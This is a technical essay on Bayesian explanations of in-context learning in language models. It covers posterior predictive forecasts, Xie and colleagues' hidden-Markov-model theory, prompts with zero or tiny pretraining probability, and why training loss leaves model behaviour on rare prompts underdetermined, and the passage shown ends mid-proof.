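# What Bayesian accounts of in-context learning imply for prompts that pretraining almost never produces

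## The Bayesian account and what it assumes about prompts

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers pretrain it on a large body of documents. At each position, the network receives the text so far and predicts the next token. The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average log loss.

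In-context learning means doing a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the pretrained model's weights. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 puts its largest probability on "Polish". Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, distinguishes two kinds of adaptation. Pretraining changes the weights over many sequences and tasks, while a prompt changes only the activations, the intermediate values the network computes as it reads. The context is whatever tokens or examples the model has received when it makes a prediction, and a prompt is a context that a user supplies.

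Nobody trained GPT-3 specifically to learn from lists of examples, so it is not obvious why next-token training should produce this ability. The Bayesian account offers an explanation based on the assumption that every pretraining document has a latent task, an unobserved rule, topic or function that shapes the whole document. A biography, for example, has a different latent task from a table of exchange rates. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the task from the opening lines, and a prompt full of examples calls for the same inference.

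Some notation makes this precise. The pretraining distribution, written p, is the probability distribution that generates the training sequences. The prior p(θ) is the probability of each latent task θ before any context appears. Once there is a context c, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

p(θ | c) = p(c | θ) p(θ) / p(c)

Here p(c | θ), the likelihood, is the probability that task θ would produce the context, and p(c) is the sum of the numerator over all tasks. The posterior predictive is the forecast of the next output y that results from averaging the tasks' forecasts, each weighted by its posterior probability:

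p(y | c) = Σ p(y | c, θ) p(θ | c), summing over θ

### A worked example

Suppose the pretraining documents are lists of countries, each followed by a city, and there are only two latent tasks. The task is to name each country's capital in a quarter of the documents and its largest city in the other three quarters. Under both tasks, one entry in ten is wrong, and when a country's capital is not its largest city, the wrong entry gives one in place of the other. Each country is equally likely to appear under either task, so the countries drop out of the calculation.

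A context with three demonstrations might read France, Paris; Japan, Tokyo; Turkey, Ankara. Paris and Tokyo are correct under both tasks, but Ankara is correct only under the capital task because Istanbul is larger. The likelihood of the three cities is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 under the capital task and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 under the largest-city task. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.18225 and 0.06075. Dividing each by their sum, 0.243, gives posterior probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If the next country is Canada, the posterior predictive probability of Ottawa is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, which leaves 0.30 for Toronto.

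The first two demonstrations did not distinguish between the tasks, and the third alone reversed the odds. Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters. If both had been a million times smaller, dividing by their sum would have given the same posterior. Bayes' rule therefore gives a well-defined posterior even for an extremely improbable context, provided that the context's probability is above zero.

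### Why the best predictor is the posterior predictive

So far this only describes what an ideal reasoner would do. A short derivation from the training loss connects it to language models.

Let q(y | c) be any predictor, and fix one context c. Under p the next token is y with probability p(y | c), so the expected loss of q at this context is −Σ p(y | c) log q(y | c), summing over y. Adding and subtracting Σ p(y | c) log p(y | c) splits the expression in two:

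−Σ p(y | c) log p(y | c) + Σ p(y | c) log [ p(y | c) / q(y | c) ]

The first part is the entropy of the next token, which does not depend on q. The second part is the KL divergence of q from p at this context, which is the average extra log loss from predicting with q when p is true. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p give every token the same probability. So the best forecast at c is p(y | c). Expanding p(y | c) over the latent task, using the law of total probability, gives the posterior predictive defined above.

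It remains to average over contexts. The result is an identity, which Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, use to measure how far a trained network falls short of the ideal:

expected loss of q = expected loss of the posterior predictive + average over contexts drawn from p of KL( p(· | c) ‖ q(· | c) )

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) point out, in their own proof of the result in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, that the argument does not depend on the kind of network. They also clarify that the posterior is over latent tasks and that the result implies no uncertainty over the network's weights. The network does not need to hold an explicit list of tasks and update it, because the claim concerns only which outputs the network gives for which inputs.

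Because the last term is an average over contexts, a departure from Bayes' rule at context c raises the training loss in proportion to p(c). In the example of the cities, a model that gave Ottawa a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.7 would lose about 0.12 bits each time that context came up, so the effect on the training loss would depend on how often it did. Training therefore does less to make a model match the Bayesian forecast in contexts that are rarer in pretraining.

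### Prompts that pretraining would rarely produce

This complicates a theory of prompting, because a typical prompt would not appear in a training document. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) built their theory around that mismatch in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*.

In their model of pretraining, every document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each state it visits. The latent task, which they call a concept, fixes the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A biography, for example, might typically move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To generate a document, one draws a task from the prior and runs its process from beginning to end, so p is a mixture of hidden Markov models.

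A prompt consists of n examples, each k tokens long, followed by a test input. All of them share one task, θ₀, but each example begins in a new state drawn from a separate start distribution, and a delimiter such as a line break separates the examples. Within an example, the tokens follow θ₀ just as they would in pretraining, but the transitions between examples are unnatural. After "German", a biography would go on to an occupation, whereas the prompt jumps to "Mahatma Gandhi". Each additional example adds another such jump, so the prompt has a very low probability under p.

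Can Bayes' rule still find θ₀? Xie and colleagues compare each rival task θ with θ₀ through the average log-likelihood ratio per example:

r(θ) = (1/n) log [ p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ₀) ]

The rival's posterior weight relative to θ₀ is the ratio of their priors times exp(n r(θ)). If r(θ) settles at a negative value, that weight shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. At r(θ) = −0.2, the exponential factor is about 0.14 after ten examples and less than 0.0001 after fifty. The joins lower the likelihood under every task, but most of that reduction cancels in the ratio. They hinder inference only to the extent that they are more probable under a wrong task than under the right one.

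Bounding this harm leads to the central condition of the paper, which they call distinguishability. For every rival θ it requires

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε(start) + ε(delim)

The left side measures the evidence in one example. KLⱼ is the average divergence between the true distribution of the example's j-th token and the distribution predicted under θ. The right side bounds the error from the joins between examples. The term ε(delim) equals 2 log(c₂/c₁) + log(c₄/c₃), where c₁ is a lower bound on the probability of moving to a delimiter under θ₀ and c₂ is an upper bound on that probability under the other tasks. The probability that a document starts with a delimiter lies between c₃ and c₄. The term ε(start) equals log(1/s), where s is a lower bound on the probability of every starting state under θ₀.

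If the condition holds, then as n grows, the most probable output under p, given the prompt, becomes the most probable output under the prompt's own distribution. The predictor's error rate falls to the lowest that any predictor could achieve. The theorem covers only the most probable output, so the probabilities themselves may still be wrong.

Both sides of the condition are measured per example, so if a prompt's joins outweigh its evidence, adding more examples cannot help, but making them longer can. If the joins reduce the log-likelihood by at most 3 units per example and each token contributes 0.4 units of evidence, examples of eight tokens satisfy the condition and examples of seven do not. A prompt that fails the condition may still lead to accurate predictions, because a rival that the evidence cannot separate from θ₀ must predict much the same tokens. Under some further assumptions,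 Xie and colleagues prove that the excess error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k.

How much does this establish about strange prompts in general? Two of the assumptions carry most of the weight.

The first assumption is that the model fits p exactly. Xie and colleagues assume this from the start, which lets them treat the model's output as the conditional distribution of p, and their proof involves no neural network. The training loss enforces agreement only on average over p, and these prompts are rare under p. Exact fit is therefore a strong assumption for the very prompts where the theorem relies on it, and real models can violate it.

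The second assumption is that the joins keep a non-zero probability. Under θ₀, every hidden state must be reachable from every other with a probability above some fixed floor s, and each token must have at least one state that can emit it. Every prompt then lies inside the support of p, the set of contexts with non-zero probability under pretraining. In the formula, ε(start) grows without limit as s approaches zero, and the guarantee disappears. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian inference could not identify a prompt's task if the prompt had zero probability under that task.

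They also assume that θ₀ belongs to the family of pretraining tasks, and that the examples start roughly as text after a delimiter would in pretraining. Together, these assumptions describe a fairly mild kind of improbable prompt, in which ordinary passages are joined in an unusual way.

### The GINC experiments

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built an artificial dataset, GINC (Generative In-Context learning dataset), from a mixture of five hidden Markov models. It contains 1,000 training documents and about 10 million tokens, with vocabularies of 50, 100 or 150 tokens. They trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older recurrent design, and tested both on prompts with 0 to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts.

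Removing parts of the set-up showed that the mixture of tasks matters. A transformer trained on a single task gained nothing from extra examples. In-context learning also did not appear after training on random transitions, although that data contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, so exposure to unusual pairs is not enough. It also failed when the prompts came from five new tasks outside the training family, as one might expect of a model that can only select among tasks it learned in training.

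Other results fit the theory less well. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In a variant with more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, and recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar prompt format initially interferes with the model's predictions.

The comparison between architectures is perhaps the most telling. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of length 10, a 16-layer transformer reached 84.7% accuracy and an LSTM reached 95.8%, despite the LSTM's slightly worse loss on held-out pretraining documents (1.35 against 1.33). Two models that fitted p exactly would have given identical answers. Xie and colleagues also report that 12- and 16-layer transformers with equal loss differed in accuracy, but the uncertainty intervals overlap, and the order reverses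 with a vocabulary of 150 tokens. In a post for the Stanford AI Lab blog, members of the team list the effects of architecture and training among the things their framework leaves out, along with tasks missing from pretraining.

### How closely small transformers match the exact forecast

The GINC experiments measured whether models gave the right answer. More recent experiments compare a model's full predicted distribution with the exact posterior predictive distribution. They use contexts that the training distribution covers, and the model's predictions often match the exact ones very closely.

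*Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) gives a construction that lets a transformer represent such a forecast for one family of problems, Gaussian process regression. The transformer's layers carry out gradient descent towards the mean and variance of the posterior predictive, and further steps turn these into probabilities.

Agarwal and colleagues gave a transformer of 2.7 million parameters a hidden one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, revealed one pair at a time. The exact forecast for a new input is uniform over the outputs not yet used. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings, so the model could not have memorised them, but the entropy of its forecasts differed from the exact value by only 0.003 bits on average. On a task that required tracking the state of a hidden Markov model, the error was 0.000075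 bits at the training length. A network of similar size without attention or recurrence was off by 1.85 bits on the matching task, so a model's architecture affects whether training reaches the optimum that the loss defines.

Feder and Urbanke tested whether a network learns the prior as well as the updating. They trained one transformer on coins whose chance of landing heads was either 0.2 or 0.8, and a second on coins whose chance could be anything from 0 to 1. After two heads and one tail, the exact forecast for another head is 0.68 under the first prior and 0.60 under the second. On coins of the first kind, the first transformer's total loss over 256 tosses was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the two exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, which matches the transformers' difference to well within sampling error. Matching exact Bayes took deeper transformers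 and more training when the tokens concealed that their source combined two independent processes. After 1,024 tokens from such a source, exact Bayes was 0.038 bits per token worse than a predictor that knew the source. Two-layer transformers were about 0.14 bits worse than that predictor, and eight-layer ones with more training were about 0.04 bits worse.

Feder and Urbanke caution that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior, and different posteriors can produce identical forecasts. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, try to estimate the posterior more directly. They let a trained transformer continue a context many times and estimate the latent task from each completed sequence. The spread of the estimates approximates the posterior implicit in the model's predictions, and starting from an empty context gives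 the implicit prior. For a transformer trained on coins with a uniform prior, the implicit prior and the implicit posterior after a context of 5 ones and 27 zeros both closely matched the exact distributions. The method relies on regularities in the model's continuations that nobody can yet verify properly, but its results agree with the loss comparisons.

The Bayesian account is well supported at small scale for contexts like those produced in training. But users can write other kinds of prompts, such as one that contains a string no pretraining task could generate or one that demonstrates a rule none of the tasks includes. What does the account predict for these prompts, and does anything in training make the model's behavior match that prediction?

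## Sorting prompts by pretraining probability and applying Bayes' rule to each kind

A prompt can be foreign to pretraining because no pretraining task could generate its text, or because its author followed a rule that is not among the pretraining tasks. Bayes' rule works very differently in these two cases, so it helps to sort a prompt first. Three questions, asked in order, are enough to sort it.

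1. Could any task in the prior have generated this text? If every task with a prior above zero gives the text a likelihood of zero, then p(c) is zero, the context is an unsupported prompt, and the sorting stops.
2. Is the rule that generated the prompt among the tasks in the prior? If not, the rule is an unsupported task, even though other tasks could have generated the same text.
3. Do prompts of this kind turn up in pretraining often enough for their completions to affect the training loss? If so, the prompt is covered. If not, it is an improbable string from a supported task.

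| Kind of prompt | What Bayes' rule gives |
|---|---|
| Covered prompt | A definite forecast, which training rewards the model for matching |
| Improbable string from a supported task | A definite forecast, which depends on how the tasks' likelihoods compare |
| Unsupported prompt | 0/0, so no forecast |
| Possible prompt from an unsupported task | A definite forecast, averaged over tasks that are all wrong |

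The earlier example of the cities illustrates most of these. Its documents list either capitals or largest cities, with occasional slips from one to the other. The prompt about France, Japan and Turkey is covered. A prompt containing "Turkey, Izmir" is unsupported, because both tasks allow only Ankara or Istanbul. A third prompt, "Morocco, Casablanca; Turkey, Ankara", follows a different rule, listing whichever of the capital and the largest city comes first in the alphabet. Casablanca is Morocco's largest city and Ankara is Turkey's capital, so the two entries cancel out as evidence and the posterior stays at the prior. Bayes' rule still gives a forecast for Australia, but a poor one, because it assigns Canberra a probability of 0.30 while the alphabetical rule always gives Canberra.

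The second question is about where a prompt came from, which is not an input to Bayes' rule. "Turkey, Ankara; Canada, Ottawa" leads to the same posterior whether its author was listing capitals or following the alphabet. An unsupported task can therefore make a forecast wrong but cannot by itself make it undefined.

The third question is about kinds of prompt because almost any long text is improbable as an individual string. If each token of an ordinary English passage carries three bits, a 100-token passage has a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁹⁰. Models still predict such passages well because the passages resemble many others. A prompt has negligible probability in the relevant sense if it belongs to a kind so rare that the training loss hardly depends on how the model completes prompts of that kind.

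### Why a tiny probability does no harm by itself

Consider a prompt made of 50 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, followed by the same 50 tokens again. Suppose that a few pretraining documents consist of random tokens throughout, and that a few consist of 50 random tokens and then an exact copy. Call these two tasks "random" and "repeat". Both give the first half the same probability:

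50,000⁻⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁻²³⁵

Suppose a prompt is a long sequence of random tokens followed by an exact copy of that sequence. No corpus will contain that string unless someone deliberately puts it there. But the first half has the same probability under the "repeat" and "random" tasks, so it cancels from the odds. In the second half, "repeat" gives each token a probability of 1 and "random" gives it 1/50,000, so each repeated token multiplies the odds of "repeat" over "random" by 50,000.

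This overwhelms almost any prior. If "repeat" is a trillion times rarer than "random" in pretraining, its prior odds are 10⁻¹². The odds rise to 5 × 10⁻⁸ after one repeated token, 0.0025 after two, and 125 after three. From the fourth repeated token on, the correct token's posterior predictive probability is above 0.99.

The random first half of the prompt is evidence against other tasks, even English prose, which is far more common in pretraining than random tokens. If the tokens really are uniform, any other forecast has a higher log loss on average. English prose concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each position and gives most of the vocabulary much less than 1/50,000, so it nearly always assigns the actual token a lower probability than "random" does.

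Trained language models can do this kind of copying, though imperfectly. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) attributes it to induction heads, transformer components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. When researchers disable these heads, the models can no longer copy sequences verbatim. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports a test of 1.7-billion-parameter models on random sequences repeated once. Standard models predicted the second half less well as the distance between a token and its copy grew, whereas models with an extra copying component were almost perfect at every length.

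The exact Bayesian prediction would hardly change with distance. Even if long-range copies were a million times rarer in pretraining than short-range ones, two more repeated tokens would offset that rarity. The limits of the standard network therefore explain the decline better than the improbability of the string does.

### Zero divided by zero

Bayes' rule divides by p(c), and for an unsupported prompt both the numerator and the denominator are zero. One might hope to avoid the division by writing the rule as a product:

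p(c, y) = p(y | c) p(c)

Let p(c, y) be the probability of the context followed by y. If p(c) is zero, p(c, y) is also zero, and the equation p(c, y) = p(y | c) × p(c) becomes 0 = p(y | c) × 0. Every value of p(y | c) satisfies this, as Myrvold (2014) points out in *You Can’t Always Get What You Want*.

Formal languages make it easy to construct such prompts. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) uses a language in which every string is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's. After "aab", the next letter must be b. If it is a instead, the context becomes "aaba", which no string in the language begins with. The pretraining distribution gives "aaba" zero probability and does not determine what comes after it. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) constructs similar prompts for six languages. In one, all parentheses and brackets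 must be properly nested, but the prompt starts with a closing parenthesis.

If a prompt is impossible under the pretraining distribution, so is every continuation of it, and p(c) stays at zero however many examples follow. Xie and colleagues analysed prompts whose joins between examples were improbable but still possible, so p(c) was above zero.

It is tempting to read an undefined forecast as an even split between the possible next tokens. But an even split is a particular forecast, and p gives no more support to it than to any other. A mixture shows how arbitrary the choice is. Take any other distribution r that can produce the context, and give it a small share e of pretraining:

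pₑ = (1 − e) p + e r

On a context where p(c) = 0, the terms from p vanish and e cancels:

pₑ(y | c) = e r(c, y) / [e r(c)] = r(y | c)

The mixture's forecast is the same as r's, whether e is a tenth or 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If one choice of r always follows "abaa" with b, and another always follows it with a, the two resulting mixtures predict different letters with certainty, even as e shrinks towards zero.

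Both mixtures are also nearly indistinguishable from p on ordinary documents. Since pₑ is never smaller than (1 − e) p, using it instead of p adds at most −log(1 − e) to the average log loss. With e at one in a billion, that is about 1.4 billionths of a bit per document. To get a forecast for "abaa", we therefore have to add a rule for what the ideal predictor does on unsupported prompts, which we can call a reference extension. Mészáros and colleagues propose one that favours simple rules, but it does not follow from p.

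### When rare noise decides the answer

Whether any prompts are unsupported in practice depends on how one defines p. If p is the list of documents in the training corpus, nearly every new prompt has probability zero. If p is the process by which people and machines produce text, including typing errors and corrupted files, arguably no finite string has probability zero. Giving every token a small nonzero probability at every position removes the zeros altogether.

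This makes the forecast well defined, but it can also let the noise determine the forecast. Suppose the second half of the repeated string copies ten tokens correctly and then contains one wrong token, where the prompt stops. The exact "repeat" task could not have produced this prompt, so its posterior probability drops to zero. If "random" is the only other task that could have, the forecast for the next token is uniform, and the token that would resume the copy gets a probability of 1/50,000.

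Now add some imperfect copies to pretraining, amounting to one document in a trillion. In these documents each copied token has a 1% chance of coming out as a random token instead. Some of the writers carry on copying after an error, and others give up and write random tokens from then on. Up to the error, the two groups assign the prompt the same probability. It exceeds the probability under "random" by a factor of

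(0.99 × 50,000)¹⁰ × 0.01 ≈ 10⁴⁵

This easily makes up for a prior of one in a trillion, so nearly all of the posterior goes to the imperfect copies. How it divides between those that resume after an error and those that don't depends only on how common each group is. If nine in ten imperfect copies resume, the probability that the copy resumes at the next token is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, and if one in ten resumes, it is about 0.10.

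Bayes' rule applies here and gives one correct forecast for each value of p, but nobody could determine the true p from a realistic amount of data. A corpus of ten billion documents would probably not contain a single imperfect copy, let alone enough to distinguish 0.89 from 0.10. The Bayesian forecast for prompts like this one is therefore defined, but saying so is not very informative.

If nine more correctly copied tokens followed the error, the posterior would move to the writers who resume copying, almost regardless of their prior share. Writers who gave up would be extremely unlikely to produce those tokens by chance.

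### Continuous data and the choice of a limit

Many experiments on in-context learning use numbers instead of words. When outputs vary continuously, any exact list of them has probability zero under every task. If we applied the first sorting question literally, we would classify every such prompt as unsupported, yet researchers routinely compute posteriors for them.

For prompts made of real numbers, Bayes' rule can be applied using probability densities. The density f(x) of a number x is the probability of a small interval around x divided by the interval's width. Suppose one task generates numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and another from a normal distribution with mean 1, both with standard deviation 1, and the tasks have equal priors. If the prompt is the number 1, a small interval of width w around it has a probability of about 0.242w under the task with mean 0 and 0.399w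 under the task with mean 1. The width cancels in Bayes' rule, so the posterior probability of the task with mean 1 is 0.399/(0.242 + 0.399), or about 0.62.

For continuous data, a context counts as supported if every small region around it has positive probability. If all the tasks generate numbers strictly between 0 and 1, a prompt containing the number 7 is unsupported. Bayes' rule gives 0/0 for every small region around that prompt, so there is no limit to take as the regions shrink.

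Even within the support, the laws of probability do not fix every forecast. They constrain conditional probabilities only through averages over sets of contexts, and changing a function on a set of total probability zero (a null set) does not affect those averages. Easwaran explains in *Conditional Probabilities* that two valid versions of the forecast can disagree, but only on a null set. Someone who draws prompts at random from pretraining will almost surely never encounter such a disagreement, but a user who chooses a prompt deliberately could.

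A distribution can have at most one continuous density, because two continuous densities that differ at a point also differ throughout a small region around it, and so give that region different probabilities. Requiring continuity therefore often determines which density to use, but Easwaran sees no good reason to suppose that a continuous density always exists.

Another difficulty is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Suppose a point chosen uniformly at random from the surface of a globe lies on a particular great circle through the poles. A third of the circle is within 30 degrees of a pole, which suggests that the point has a 1/3 probability of being that close to one. Another approach treats the circle as a pair of opposite meridians and approximates it by thin wedges between neighbouring meridians. The wedges are widest at the equator and taper to nothing at the poles, so most of their area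 is far from the poles, and the probability in the limit is (2 − √3)/2, or about 0.13.

Easwaran sharpens the conflict by keeping the same circle and the same stretches of it but redrawing the lines of longitude so that the new poles lie where the circle used to cross the equator. The stretches near the old poles now lie around the new equator, where the new wedges are widest, so their probability is 1/2. Approximating the circle by a band of even width gives 1/3. Nothing about the circle favours one of these limits over the others, and Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, notes that strips of uneven width would give other values.

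The usual solution, which goes back to Kolmogorov, is to make a conditional probability depend on a family of alternatives as well as on the event. Learning which meridian a point lies on is different from learning which parallel of latitude it lies on, even when both describe the same circle. Similarly, suppose X and Y are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they turn out to be equal. The probability that X is more than 1 away from zero is about 0.16 if we learned they were equal by measuring their difference, and about 0.37 if we learned it by measuring their ratio.

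The paradox does not arise for text, because there are only countably many finite strings of tokens, and each has a definite probability, zero or positive. It usually does not arise for numerical prompts either, because the model receives the actual values, and the natural alternatives are the other values that could have stood in the same places. Changing the units rescales the densities in the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule by the same factor, which cancels. The paradox is a danger mainly for a theorist who conditions on a description, such as "the examples lie exactly on a straight line", without specifying how the examples might have departed from it.

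### Does it help to treat conditional probability as basic?

Some philosophers deny that conditional probabilities have to come from a ratio. Hájek gives the example of a number drawn from a continuous distribution and a fair coin tossed independently. Given that the number is exactly x, the probability of heads is surely 1/2, although the ratio formula yields 0/0. Likewise, the probability of any possible event given itself is surely 1. Hájek concludes that conditional probability is the basic notion and that the ratio formula is merely a constraint on it when the denominator is positive.

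Karl Popper had already supplied axioms for such a theory. The most important one here is

P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C)

If C is certain, this reduces to the ordinary product rule. The axiom involves no division, so P(A | B) can have a value even when P(B) is zero.

In Easwaran's example, statement A has probability 1/2 and statement B has probability 0, and Popper's axioms allow P(A | B) to be any number from 0 to 1. Kemeny showed in 1955 that, for a finite set of possibilities, systems of this kind amount to a stack of probability distributions. The top one gives the ordinary probabilities. If it assigns the condition a probability of zero, one applies the ratio formula to the next distribution down that assigns it a positive probability. The top distribution does not constrain the probabilities in the lower ones.

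This is the mixing argument in another form. If p is the top distribution and r supplies the one beneath it, the stack gives p's forecasts wherever p has any and r's forecasts elsewhere, as the mixture does in the limit as e shrinks to zero. Popper's axioms determine some values, such as a probability of 1 that the text begins with "ab" given the context "abaa", but they don't determine the probabilities for the next letter.

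Alfréd Rényi's theory, which philosophers often mention alongside Popper's, helps even less with this problem. It takes conditional probability as basic to handle distributions whose total is infinite, such as a uniform distribution over all real numbers. Rényi's later version also requires that any permitted condition lying inside another have positive probability given the larger one. As Easwaran observes, this rules out conditioning on events of probability zero.

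Defenders of the approach can reply that symmetry often supplies the missing values. In Hájek's example, a dart lands at random on the interval from 0 to 1. Given that it hit either 1/4 or 3/4, the probability that it hit 1/4 seems to be 1/2. Myrvold answers by describing the same throw by the square root of the dart's position. The two candidates become 1/2 and √3/2, and the density of the square root is proportional to its value. Comparing the densities at these two points gives the same event a probability of 1/(1 + √3), or about 0.37.

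Myrvold points out that treating all members of a finite set as equally probable whenever each has probability zero also has odd results. If a distribution has a sharp peak at 1/2 and we learn that the number was either 1/2 or 9/10, this convention makes the two equally probable, however many standard deviations apart they are. Symmetry works better on the sphere, where requiring invariance under rotation singles out the uniform distribution on a circle. But Myrvold argues that this requirement is a further stipulation, and that people who want probabilities conditional on events of probability zero should state which stipulations they are making.

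Myrvold's argument is more convincing for prompts. Hájek may well be right that some conditional probabilities exist even when no ratio of unconditional probabilities defines them, but the intuitions that favour particular values come from independence and geometrical symmetry. It is hard to see what similar symmetry "abaa" could have. Swapping the two letters, for instance, does not preserve the language, since a's always come before b's.

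These examples also differ in kind. The dart has to land somewhere, so an event of probability zero is bound to happen, whereas "abaa" has probability zero because it cannot occur in the language of a's and b's. Easwaran regards conditions like the dart's landing point as a real problem for the ratio formula, but doubts that probabilities given something already ruled out have any clear meaning. If something ruled out is observed anyway, one should revise one's assumptions and then condition on the observation, but the original distribution does not determine how to revise them.

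A person who receives the prompt "abaa" could reasonably conclude that it did not come from the pretraining distribution and decline to predict what follows. A language model cannot decline, because its final layer turns every context into probabilities for the next token. Reizinger and colleagues note that in their own example the pretraining distribution leaves the completion undefined, but the trained network still produces one.

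## What pretraining does and does not fix about rare prompts

Even when Bayes' rule gives a definite forecast, only training makes a network's output match it, and training enforces this less strongly in rarer contexts. The excess loss bounds how far the model's output can differ from the forecast.

### How errors on rare prompts hide in the average loss

Draw a context by choosing a pretraining document at random and cutting it at a random position, and let p(c) be the probability of ending up with context c. Let D(c) be the KL divergence of the model's forecast from the posterior predictive at c. As derived earlier, the model's excess loss, d, is the average of this divergence:

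d = Σ p(c) D(c), summing over all contexts

Now take a class of contexts with total probability m, such as all contexts that consist of question-and-answer pairs. No term in the sum is negative, so the terms for this class add up to at most d. Dividing by m turns their sum into an average over the class:

average of D(c) over the class ≤ d/m

If a model with excess loss d is perfect outside a class of mass m, its average divergence within the class is d/m. Suppose d is 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the class has a mass of 0.1, the average divergence is at most 0.1 nats, so the model has to follow the posterior predictive fairly closely. If the mass is 10⁻⁶, the limit is 10,000 nats, which is no constraint in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that ignored the context and gave every token the same probability would diverge by at most log 50,000, or 10.8 nats.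 A model could do this throughout a class with a mass of 0.0009 and, if it were perfect elsewhere, still keep its excess loss below 0.01 nats.

Confident mistakes on rare prompts can also add little to the average loss. If the exact forecast gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, swapping them raises the expected loss by 1.76 nats. Doing so throughout a class with a mass of 10⁻⁶ adds less than two millionths of a nat to the average loss. The imperfect copies described earlier made up one pretraining document in a trillion, and the exact forecast gave a probability of 0.89 to resuming the copy after an error. A model that gave it 0.5 would have an expected loss about 0.35 nats higher each time, and its average loss per document would rise by less than 10⁻¹² nats.

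The ratio d/m is only an upper bound, and a model may do much better. A class with a mass of 10⁻⁶ appears about ten million times in a corpus of ten trillion tokens, which may be plenty for a network to learn from. But the excess loss would have to be below 10⁻⁷ to guarantee, from the loss alone, an average divergence of 0.1 nats on that class. Nobody can check this for natural text, because the ideal predictor's loss is unknown.

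### Why the class matters more than the string

Although a user submits a single prompt, we have to reason about classes of prompts because the ceiling is useless for any single long string. After the ordinary English passage with a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰, it would allow a divergence of 10⁸⁸ nats. But ordinary passages together make up most of the pretraining distribution, so their average divergence cannot be much larger than d.

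Individual contexts can exceed the bound on a class's average divergence. At most a fraction d/(mt) of the class, measured by probability, can have a divergence above t. If half of all contexts are English and d is 0.01, at most 2% of the English contexts can have a divergence above one nat. A list of unrelated facts in English belongs to this class, but it could easily be among that 2%. A narrower class containing only such lists would have an average more relevant to the prompt, but the bound on that average would be higher because the class has less probability mass.

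The loss also does not force a model to treat similar prompts alike. A model could match the posterior predictive on all but one context in a million, with the exceptions picked by an arbitrary rule, and its loss would hardly change. If trained networks rarely behave like this, the reason is their inductive bias. Inductive bias is whatever leads training to one solution among those that fit the data equally well, including the architecture, the initial weights and the optimiser.

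### Different completions at nearly the same loss

A class with a mass of exactly zero drops out of the sum. Reizinger and colleagues call a model's behaviour on such prompts non-identifiable, because even unlimited data from p would not determine it. Two models can both reach the lowest possible training and test loss and still complete such a prompt differently.

Their experiment uses the earlier language of a's and b's, in which every string has as many a's as b's and all the a's come before the b's. If a prompt breaks the ordering rule, no completion can make the string grammatical, but a completion can still make the numbers of a's and b's equal. For example, adding "bb" to "abaaabab" gives five of each.

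Reizinger and colleagues trained a small five-layer transformer on strings of up to 256 letters and tested it on all 256 eight-letter prompts, only five of which can begin a grammatical string. For the others, they measured how often the completed text had equal numbers of a's and b's. They compared ordinary training with two variants that added a loss term for completions of ungrammatical prompts. The target completions balanced the letters in the oracle variant and left the text with one extra a or b in the adversarial variant.

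| Training | Validation loss | Completions that balance the letters | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9% to 62.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% in every run |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4% to 100% |

The losses are close, and the variant with the lowest loss also balanced the letters most often. This does not weaken the argument, because the validation strings are all grammatical, so how a model completes an ungrammatical prompt does not directly affect its validation loss.

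The two variants saw extra data, so in effect they learned from a different distribution. The added term acts as the distribution r did in the earlier mixture argument, supplying forecasts where p has none. The comparison shows that one architecture can produce very different completions with nearly the same fit to p, but not that ordinary training would often reach the extremes.

The spread among the ordinary runs is cleaner evidence. With the same data and architecture, the share of balanced completions varied by 29 percentage points across 20 random seeds. An untrained network produced no balanced completions, so the trained models did learn something from grammatical strings that carried over to ungrammatical ones. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, since the loss does not depend on how a model completes ungrammatical prompts.

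### A nearly perfect model that fails at in-context learning

If every string had a probability above zero, only one predictor would reach the lowest possible loss. But real models only come close to that loss, and Reizinger and colleagues prove that a model can do so and still answer incorrectly. Their Proposition 3.1 concerns the mixture of hidden Markov models studied by Xie and colleagues. The mixture's exact posterior predictive picks the right answer once the prompt has enough examples. But for any ε > 0 and every sufficiently large number of examples n, some model within KL divergence ε of the mixture picks a wrong answer after n examples.

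The proof constructs this model, qₙ, by copying p almost everywhere. The exception is the answer position after a prompt with n examples. Suppose p gives the most probable answer there a probability of a₁ and the runner-up a₂. The new model replaces these with

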